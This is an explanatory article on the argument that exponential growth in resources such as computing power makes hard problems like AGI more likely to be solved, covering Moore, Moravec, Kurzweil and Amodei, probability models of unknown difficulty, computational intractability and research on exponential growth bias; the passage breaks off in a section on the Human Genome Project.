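# Exponential growth as a reason to take hard problems such as AGI seriously: the argument and its objections

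## What does the argument from exponential growth claim?

The argument from exponential growth concerns problems that look hopelessly hard with current means. Its proponents hold that if those means grow exponentially, the size of today's shortfall is a poor guide to how long the problem will stay unsolved. Its best-known application is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Engineers, inventors and company heads have put forward versions of the argument since the 1970s. Critics reply that exponential growth eventually stops, that the growing quantity may have little to do with the problem, and that people use the word "exponential" to justify wishful thinking.

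### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period. Savings that earn 7% a year, for example, double about every ten years, a period called their doubling time. Linear growth instead adds the same amount in each period. In the table, both kinds of growth start at 1.

| Steps | Linear (add 1 each step) | Exponential (double each step) | Orders of magnitude gained by doubling |
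|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 3 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 6 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | about 9 |

Suppose two quantities start at 1, and at each step one doubles while the other grows by 1. After one step both equal 2. After thirty steps the first is about 35 million times the second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

Nearly all of the growth comes late. After 20 doublings, the quantity is only about a thousandth of what it will be after 30. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil illustrates this with an old story in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first half of the board takes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the whole board takes 18 million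 trillion.

On an ordinary graph, a quantity that grows exponentially looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil gives the example of the early Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, when hardly anyone outside the field noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later, when everyone did. Both increases are fourfold, so they have the same height on a logarithmic scale.

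### What counts as AGI

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general.

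Part of the trouble is that generality and level of skill are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole Internet.

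In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. This matters for the argument from exponential growth because a forecaster who says a trend could reach AGI has said little until it is clear what they mean by AGI.

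### Four premises and two conclusions

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Some quantity grows exponentially.
2. That quantity bears on the problem: more of it brings a solution nearer.
3. The growth will last long enough.
4. The level needed to solve the problem lies within the growth's reach.

Therefore the problem deserves a higher probability of solution, and more attention, than its present difficulty suggests.

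People who make the argument seldom state all of this. A rising line on a chart supports only the claim that something has grown exponentially so far, and the audience infers the rest.

Each of the other premises can fail even if exponential growth continues. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt, and this holds however fast computers become. Faster computers do help with breaking codes by brute force, since each doubling in speed lets an attacker search a key one bit longer in the same time. But an attacker who can search an 80-bit key would need 176 more doublings to search a 256-bit key, and few people would trust any trend to last that long.

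The argument's conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a problem that looks impossible today may be solved within a few decades, so it is unwise to dismiss it because it is hard now. The strong form is that the problem will be solved by a specific year.

The strong form requires much more. To name a year, one must estimate the growth rate and the level required, and also assume that nothing else, such as a missing idea, will delay the work. An error in any of these changes the date. The weak form requires only that the premises be plausible together. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 60% chance of being true, and each later premise a 60% chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 13%. That doesn't justify announcing a date, but it is far too high to ignore when the matter is important.

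Many objections therefore refute only one of the two conclusions. A sceptic who shows that growth in computing will slow in 2030 has refuted a forecast of AGI for 2032 but has not ruled out AGI in 2050. To overturn the weak conclusion, the sceptic has to show that the growing quantity is nearly irrelevant to the problem, or that it will level off well short of what the problem demands. Believers also fail to keep the two conclusions separate when they defend the weak one under questioning and then go back to predicting specific years.

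### From Moore's chips to Kurzweil's law

This pattern of reasoning entered computing through an April 1965 magazine article by Gordon Moore, then research director of Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) describes his data, which ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with 50 to 60 components in 1965. On a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a straight line, with a doubling every year. Moore extended the line by ten years and arrived at 65,000 components for 1975. He later said that he had "blindly extrapolated" (Los Angeles Times, *Silicon Valley's foundation stone*, 2015), but he was more guarded in the article. There he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years (reproduced in Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Moore's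 Law proposed*). The projection came true, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

Moore made a claim about growth and how long it would last, but he did not tie it to any problem that people thought insoluble. The roboticist Hans Moravec did that in the 1970s, after finding that his laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereoscopic vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that this view went against the orthodoxy of the time. John McCarthy, his adviser and a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, a chart of computing power was almost no help in predicting when AI would succeed, and the disagreement has never fully ended.

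Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in instructions per second, most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled this up to 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He then extended the historical curve of computing power per dollar and concluded that a machine of that power would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s.

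Moravec relied on the record of machine vision to argue that hardware bears on intelligence. Computers of 1 MIPS could follow a white line, those of 10 MIPS could track complex grey patches, and those of 100 MIPS could follow a road. Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The evidence from machine vision is suggestive, but it comes from one field and stops far below human ability. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was also uncertain, rising from a trillion operations a second in 1974 to ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion by 1998.

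Kurzweil's 2001 essay turned these materials into a general doctrine. Kurzweil argues that most people hold an "intuitive linear" view of the future, in which progress continues at the pace they have recently known. They make this mistake easily because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil defends a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising. When a fellow panellist said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but estimated that it would take only 25 years because the rate doubles every decade. (A smooth doubling gives a figure closer to 30.) The essay's more solid example is the human genome project. Critics had pointed out that the project would take thousands of years at its early scanning speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its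 fifteen-year schedule.

AGI has no equivalent of the genome's known length or the machine for reading it, so more of the argument has to rest on estimates. Kurzweil plots the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and finds that it doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off, and he expects Moore's law to end by 2019. But the chips of Moore's law were already the fifth technology on the chart, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and Kurzweil expects a sixth to replace them.

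Kurzweil calculates the required level by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and he thought even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. His figure for the brain is about 200 times Moravec's, for example. That would be a huge disagreement in most sciences, but it amounts to less than eight doublings, or eight years at the pace Kurzweil assumed.

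Kurzweil was more careful about software than readers of the charts might expect. He conceded in the essay that hardware of the brain's capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he mainly proposed copying the brain's design with scanning tools, which were also improving exponentially. In *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge, he called the software question the more controversial one and acknowledged that without an answer to it, one would have "an extremely fast calculator". He also kept to the forecast he first gave in the 1980s, that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. Whether his dated forecasts came true is a separate question from whether the reasoning is sound.

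### Amodei and "the end of the exponential"

In 2026 the most prominent advocate of the argument was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, rather than from a comparison of computers with brains. He can therefore link the growing quantity to the problem using measurements of AI itself, which Moravec and Kurzweil largely lacked. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the goal as "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The essay argues that if the exponential continues,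 "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the most surprising thing about the previous three years was how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He had just described models advancing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student and on towards doctoral and professional work. By "the end" he meant the point where AI reaches human-level ability and beyond, not a levelling off of progress. Patel understood him this way and asked why that point should be one year away and not ten. Amodei also said that training on more data and computing power was still bringing gains. He did expect Anthropic's revenue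 growth to slow, because revenue had grown about tenfold a year and could not outgrow the world economy.

Amodei separates a weaker claim from a stronger one in his answer to Patel. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought success was "much more likely than anyone thinks", perhaps 50%. By 2026 he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He also said that AI had not yet reached AGI.

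Anthropic plans for exponential growth but does not stake its survival on predicting the exact year. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to order computing power ahead of demand. Amodei explained that if he bought enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt, so he buys less. Revenue also depends on how fast customers adopt the technology, and Amodei is less sure of that than of the technology itself.

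Amodei put the argument most compactly in a mid-2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, where he said that if something doubles every six months, then two years before it reaches the goal it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there. The arithmetic is right, since there are four doublings in two years, but the argument assumes we know where the goal is. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) applies the same idea to governments, arguing that for years they saw AI as no more important than the latest consumer app because they looked only at what it could do at the time.

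By September, Amodei was drawing a more worried conclusion from exponential growth. He told CBS News that progress that doubles from one to two, four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two was "a warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). He added that there was no need to panic, and The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026) reports that by slowing down he meant testing more rigorously before each release.

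## Why would exponential growth bring a very hard problem within reach?

Amodei's arithmetic works for any goal at a known distance. Suppose that people have already spent a total of E on a problem, that this total doubles every τ years, and that a solution needs D. After t years the total is E × 2^(t/τ). Setting this equal to D, dividing by E and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

wait = τ × log₂(D/E)

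The fraction D/E is the shortfall, and its logarithm is the number of doublings that make it up. D and E can be amounts, such as researchers' working years, or levels, such as the speed of the best computer, as long as both are the same kind of thing. (If yearly spending has grown exponentially for a long time, the running total doubles at the same pace.)

| Total needed, as a multiple of E | Wait if people spend a steady E each year | Wait if the total doubles every year | Wait if it doubles every two years |
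|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | about 1 million years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | about 1 billion years | 30 years | 60 years |

Each row describes a problem 1,000 times harder than the one before. Under steady spending the wait becomes 1,000 times as long, but under yearly doubling it grows by only ten years.

This is why Kurzweil worried so little about errors in his figure for the brain. In a discussion recorded in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be far more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that even a factor of a billion would add only twenty-six years. The arithmetic is sound, but it answers Rothstein only if more computing power is enough to handle the extra intricacy.

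The formula is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time. Suppose a resource must grow a millionfold and is expected to double every year, which gives a wait of about 20 years. If the forecaster has underestimated the difficulty a thousandfold, the forecast will be ten years too short. If the difficulty is exactly right but the resource doubles only every two years, the forecast will be 20 years too short. Arguments about AGI have often centred on how much computing the brain does, but a modest error in the growth rate can matter more.

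*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a half-joking paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory, considers when a scientist should buy a computer. The scientist has a fixed budget and can buy only one, while computers double in speed every 18 months. If a calculation would take less than 26 months on today's machine, the scientist finishes earliest by starting at once. For anything longer, the scientist finishes sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine. By the paper's formula, a calculation that would take today's computer a thousand years can finish in about 15 years, including 13 years of waiting before the purchase. A million-year calculation can finish in about 30.

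Exponential growth can be a reason both to expect a solution and to delay starting work. A scientist can wait for faster computers because other people are improving them. But if the growth comes from people working on the problem itself, they cannot all wait.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The formula needs a value for D, but for many important problems nobody knows D even to the nearest order of magnitude. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled such problems in a series that begins with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He uses nuclear fusion as an example. His models are deliberately crude, and he offers them as a starting point for rough estimates.

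The most useful of them assumes a log-uniform prior, a state of belief in which every order of magnitude of difficulty within some range is equally likely. Let the range run from x to y. On a logarithmic scale its length is ln(y/x), and a total spending of z covers ln(z/x) of it. Therefore

chance of success by a total of z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds ln 2 to the numerator, so it raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x). Under exponential growth, z doubles every τ years, so the chance of having solved the problem rises linearly over time.

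Suppose a problem might take anything from a million to a billion billion hours of computing. That range spans about 40 doublings, and if the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, each doubling adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the total computing used starts at a million hours and doubles every year, the chance is 25% after ten years and 50% after twenty, and it approaches 100% after forty. If people instead use a million hours every year, the chance is 9% after ten years and 13% after forty, and it takes a thousand years to reach 25%.

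The middle of that range is a million times what people have spent at the outset. Someone who looked only at this middle estimate and current spending would call the problem hopeless, but with yearly doubling, the chance of a solution within a decade is one in four. This is the most defensible form of the argument from exponential growth, because it doesn't require anyone to know how hard the problem is.

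A log-uniform prior does require a believable range. Stretching the range to 24 orders of magnitude halves the yearly gain, and a problem with a natural scale should not get a log-uniform prior. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves makes this point about a closely related rule for predicting how long things will last. He argues that one must judge case by case whether a prior without any scale is appropriate. It is wrong for a human life because we know roughly how long people live. Similarly, a vaccine programme that has to reach a billion people has a minimum cost, so doubling a budget of $1 million barely brings success closer.

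Cotton-Barratt extends the reasoning from one problem to a field of many different problems, where he expects returns to grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. If the resources grow exponentially, the field then produces results at a steady rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law in 1978 from his observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a constant rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although other causes may contribute.

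This result implies that exponential growth in inputs brings only steady discoveries, but these can still produce exponential improvement if each one multiplies performance. For example, two advances that each halve the cost of a chip together cut it to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt suggests that Moore's law and the disappointing record in drug development may both reflect logarithmic returns. He expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field's life and worse near the end.

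### What failure so far implies

AI researchers have worked since the 1950s without settling how hard AGI is, and sceptics reasonably ask whether that failure should count against the argument. Under a log-uniform prior over AGI's difficulty, the failure raises the chance that the next doubling succeeds, because it rules out the lower part of the range and leaves the probability spread over fewer orders of magnitude.

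The table applies this to the 12-order example. Its last two columns start from a 20% belief that the problem is impossible.

| Orders of magnitude covered without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if a solution certainly exists | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, starting from 20% belief in impossibility | Belief in impossibility by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 20% |
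| 6 | 5% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 11 | 30% | 7.5% | 75% |

The second column shows a weakness of the model: near the top of the range, it gives great confidence that success is close only because we assumed that the difficulty could not exceed y. Allowing for the possibility that the problem is impossible reduces this effect. The third column still rises, so a person can reasonably become more hopeful about the next few years while losing hope that the problem has a solution at all.

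A Pareto distribution avoids the arbitrary ceiling. If people have spent z₀ without success, the chance that the problem needs more than z is (z₀/z)^α, where a smaller α means a longer tail of very hard cases. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α), however many doublings have failed. With α = 0.1, that chance is 6.7%, and ten doublings give a 50% chance of success.

The chance of success then depends heavily on how fast resources grow. Someone who has worked at a steady rate for 70 years needs another 70 to double the total effort, and has a 6.7% chance of succeeding in that time. If the total instead doubles every year, the chance is 6.7% each year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% within a decade.

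Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, applied a Pareto distribution to AGI timelines, though to waiting time rather than resources. They justify the choice partly by dimensional analysis, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a quantity's scale should use a distribution with no built-in scale. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they chose a more modest target than AGI itself and tried to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains. They compare this to an aircraft starting to taxi rather than taking off. The distribution is heavily skewed, with much of its probability in the near future and a long tail beyond, so they conclude that short-term strategies deserve more emphasis than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median.

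Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this style of reasoning to make explicit forecasts in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He treats each unit of effort since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic rule for such cases, assigns the first trial a 50% chance of success and leads to a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considers 50% implausibly high. After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he prefers a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year of work. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036.

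Exponential growth affects Davidson's estimate when he defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of a calendar year. He uses a percentage rather than a fixed amount because his uncertainty about the difficulty spans several orders of magnitude. Steady exponential growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computing power, although a later starting date explains part of the increase for computing power.

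Davidson also tries a log-uniform prior. It runs from 10^21 operations, his estimate for running a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. He reserves a 20% chance for difficulties beyond that and spreads the other 80% evenly, so each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets 4%. By 2020 AI developers had covered 2.7 orders of magnitude. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, it would cover a further 3.3 or so, and the chance of AGI by then would be 15%. At $100 billion the chance would be 29%. These percentages depend on data from 2020 and on inputs that Davidson calls highly subjective. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

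All these models treat effort as a single quantity, so any failure is evidence of difficulty. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), Nicholas Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, separates the difficulty of the problem from the quality of the attempts. His model has a solver with a fixed amount of effort at each moment, who can work on existing approaches or pay to think up a new one. Some approaches are valid and others are flawed, and the solver cannot tell which. A valid approach succeeds quickly on an easy problem and slowly on a hard one, while a flawed approach never succeeds. A lack of success may therefore mean a flawed approach or a hard problem.

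A solver who knew how hard the problem was would do best to try each approach for a fixed time and never return to it. When the difficulty is unknown, going back makes sense, because if a second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, and so it is less likely that the first approach failed because it was flawed. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on each of two approaches in turn, then divides effort between them until time 2.25.

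Wu's model also shows when persistence is rational. If even a hard problem has some chance of being solved, the solver never stops thinking up new approaches. After enough failure, the solver becomes convinced that all the approaches so far were flawed. Work on flawed approaches carries no information about difficulty, so the solver's belief about difficulty moves back toward its starting point, which was hopeful enough to justify trying. If hard problems are impossible, however, the solver stops creating approaches after a finite number.

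The resources of Wu's solver don't grow, but the result still affects how to interpret a history of exponential growth. A field that has put a thousand times more money into one approach and failed has learned a lot about that approach but perhaps little about the problem. The updates in the 12-order example would then be too strong in both directions.

### Impossible and unreachable problems

The waiting-time formula assumes that some finite amount of the growing resource will solve the problem. Mathematicians have proved that this is false for some problems. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) mentions Turing's halting problem and Hilbert's tenth problem. The latter asks for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no such method exists.

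Usually no one can prove whether a hard problem is solvable, so one can only assign a probability. Davidson tested what happens when someone starts out 20% confident that AGI is impossible. If they gave the first year of research a 1 in 300 chance of success, the failure to develop AGI by 2020 raises that figure only to 23%, but if they gave it a 1 in 10 chance, the figure rises to 67%. The failure so far is therefore stronger evidence that AGI is impossible for people who were more optimistic at the start.

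A problem can also be solvable in principle but far out of reach. Princeton's teaching page *Intractability* considers a salesman who looks for the shortest tour of 1,000 cities by trying every order. If every electron in the universe were a supercomputer running for the universe's whole lifetime, together they would carry out about 10^108 steps, but there are about 10^2,568 possible orders. Closing that gap would take about 8,200 more doublings in computing power, and no physical resource could double that many times.

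The distance to AGI does not look like that, because evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation. Getting from the largest training run of 2020 to Davidson's figure for evolution would take about 58 doublings, though few trends have lasted that long. D also depends heavily on the method. In the salesman's problem, cleverer algorithms have found the best tours through many thousands of cities.

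### Steps that take time, and resources that miss the point

Some work has to happen in order. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whatever its budget, and two such trials take ten if the design of the second depends on the result of the first. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl wrote that the sequential part of a program's work would "place an upper limit on throughput", in a passage quoted in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017). If a tenth of a job must run in sequence, adding processors can never make it more than ten times faster, although using faster processors could.

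When a research problem has to be solved in sequential steps, those steps set a minimum wait that the formula omits. Davidson simulated a version of his model in which AGI requires ten steps, one after another. With the chance of success within the first century held fixed, early success became much less likely, and the yearly chance overtook the simple model's only after about 50 years. A forecaster who knew that many steps remained would have to lower the near-term estimate further, but Davidson deliberately makes no assumption about how many steps researchers have completed.

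McCarthy objected to Moravec that the main obstacle was a lack of new ideas, while the resource that was growing was computing power. If a problem needs both, it can't be solved until the slower of the two arrives.

Research and computing power can often partly replace each other, so the rate of exchange matters. Davidson estimates it from progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, while the total number of researcher-years roughly doubled. On this evidence, one doubling of research is worth five or six doublings of computing power. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and a $100 million training run, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 13% if one doubling of computing power is worth one of research, and 4.4% if it takes ten to match one. Measuring the returns to computing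 power can narrow that range, which the waiting-time formula cannot do.

### Costs that also grow exponentially

Exponential growth loses most of its force when the cost of a problem grows exponentially with its size, as it does in code-breaking by brute force. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps. A computer that is k times faster can handle a size n′ for which 2^n′ = k × 2^n, so that

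n′ = n + log₂ k

Doubling a computer's speed lets it handle exactly one more choice. Garey and Johnson calculated how much larger a problem a computer 1,000 times faster could solve, for problems whose computing time grows at different rates. The table applies their results to problems whose largest size solvable in an hour is now 100.

| Steps for a problem of size n | Solvable size today | Solvable size with a computer 1,000 times faster |
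|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 |
| n² | 100 | about 3,160 |
| n⁵ | 100 | about 398 |
| 2^n | 100 | about 110 |
| 3^n | 100 | about 106 |

If a program takes 2^n steps on an input of size n, a machine ten times faster increases the largest input it can handle in a given time by about three, whatever the starting size. OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, an online textbook, gives the example of an hour's computing, in which the faster machine raises the limit from 13 to 16, or from 1,000 to 1,003.

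If computing power doubles every τ years, the solvable size therefore grows by one unit every τ years. Progress is linear because the exponential growth in the number of steps cancels the exponential growth in computing power. This also undoes Kurzweil's defence against large errors. A forecaster who underestimates the number of steps by a factor of a billion is off by about 30 doublings. But if a problem that seemed to need 50 more units of size really needs 500, the wait at one doubling a year is 500 years instead of 50.

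However, a running time of 2^n is often the worst case, or applies only to a particular method. Garey and Johnson give the example of the simplex method, a standard technique for planning and allocation problems, which takes exponential time on specially constructed cases but runs quickly in practice. They thought that few exponential methods were fast in practice, and they knew of no way to predict which ones would be.

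Beliefs about the best possible method can be very uncertain. Since 1999 many computer scientists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. In October 2026, two AI-generated results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, refuted the hypothesis.

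In practice, solving 3-SAT still takes as much computation as it did before Anthropic's algorithm. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the algorithm beats the best older ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lowered the threshold from 2^33,858 conditions to about 2^420, or roughly 10^126, which is far more than the number of electrons in the universe.

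*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, remains plausible. It also proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. If the hypothesis is true, then even with exponentially growing computing power, the size of the hardest 3-SAT problems we can solve will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

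## Do people, including experts, underestimate exponential growth?

Since the 1970s psychologists have found that most people badly underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by eye, much as Kurzweil says. They call this error exponential growth bias. Experts have often underestimated progress in AI too, though this bias explains only some of their mistakes.

### Experiments with numbers and graphs

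In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people a short series of past values, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to predict its value some years later. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series, in which an index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and finally 148 in 1975. If the index keeps growing about 2.7-fold a year, it will reach 22,026 by 1980, which many readers find hard to believe.

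Wagenaar and Sagaria described the errors with a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people extend it as if it multiplied by α × e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth rate they perceive, and α is their general tendency to give large numbers. A perfect judge has α = 1 and β = 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when the series was shown as numbers and 0.04 when it was shown as a graph. With α = 1, the formula predicts that someone who sees the numbers will answer about 400 for 1980 and someone who sees the graph about 180, both below the 613 given by a straight line through the last two points.

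When the researchers asked for estimates one year at a time, people multiplied by the same factor at every step rather than extending a straight line, but the factor was far too small. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) concludes that people use the correct rule with the wrong parameters.

In one experiment, 128 psychology students in Leiden saw the same rise presented as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven, probably because more numbers make each step look smaller. They were more willing to name a large number, but no more sensitive to the growth rate. If the result carries over to AI, people who follow every new model could be worse judges of the trend than people who check every two years. But the students had only 20 seconds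 for each problem, and professional forecasters have longer.

The bias shrinks when the same process is shown as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, and about a quarter of the students who predicted values got them right. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The falling price of a calculation may therefore be easier to judge than the rising number of calculations per dollar, although both describe the same trend. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people also judged epidemic curves much more accurately on logarithmic scales.

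### Loans and infections

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people what it would cost to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may answer 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists allowed for many other differences. This is a correlation, so the bias may not be the whole cause.

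*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in late March 2020, when recorded US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The case counts had been in the news, so part of the error may reflect what participants had read or heard.

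The other two studies tested whether instruction helps. In the second, a three-sentence warning that cases double every three days made guesses about the recent past more accurate but only partly corrected the error. The warning also gave participants the growth rate, which the control group did not have. The third study was a fairer test because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time before predicting the total 15 days ahead. Participants who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made only the final estimate. In both studies, the instructed group was also more willing to support social distancing.

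Intermediate steps seem to help people who already know the doubling time and only have to apply it, but they did not help in Wagenaar's experiments, where people had to work out the growth rate themselves.

The form of the question matters even more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described an outbreak to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering. The outbreak begins with 974 cases and grows by 26% a day, so it doubles every three days and reaches about a million cases in 30 days.

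| What the students learned | Median answer to "How many cases in 30 days?" | Share who guessed too few | Median answer to "How long until 1 million?" | Share who guessed too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

The median student who was told the daily growth rate was off by a factor of about 67 when estimating the number of cases after a month, but exactly right about the time needed to reach a million. Knowing about exponential growth bias did not keep the students from showing it. AGI forecasts are usually about when it will arrive, which is the easier form of the question, but the students knew both the target and the growth rate.

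### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. As he tells it, the project had read only 1% of them halfway through its schedule. But output was doubling every year, and 1% is only seven doublings from completion, since 2^7 is 128.

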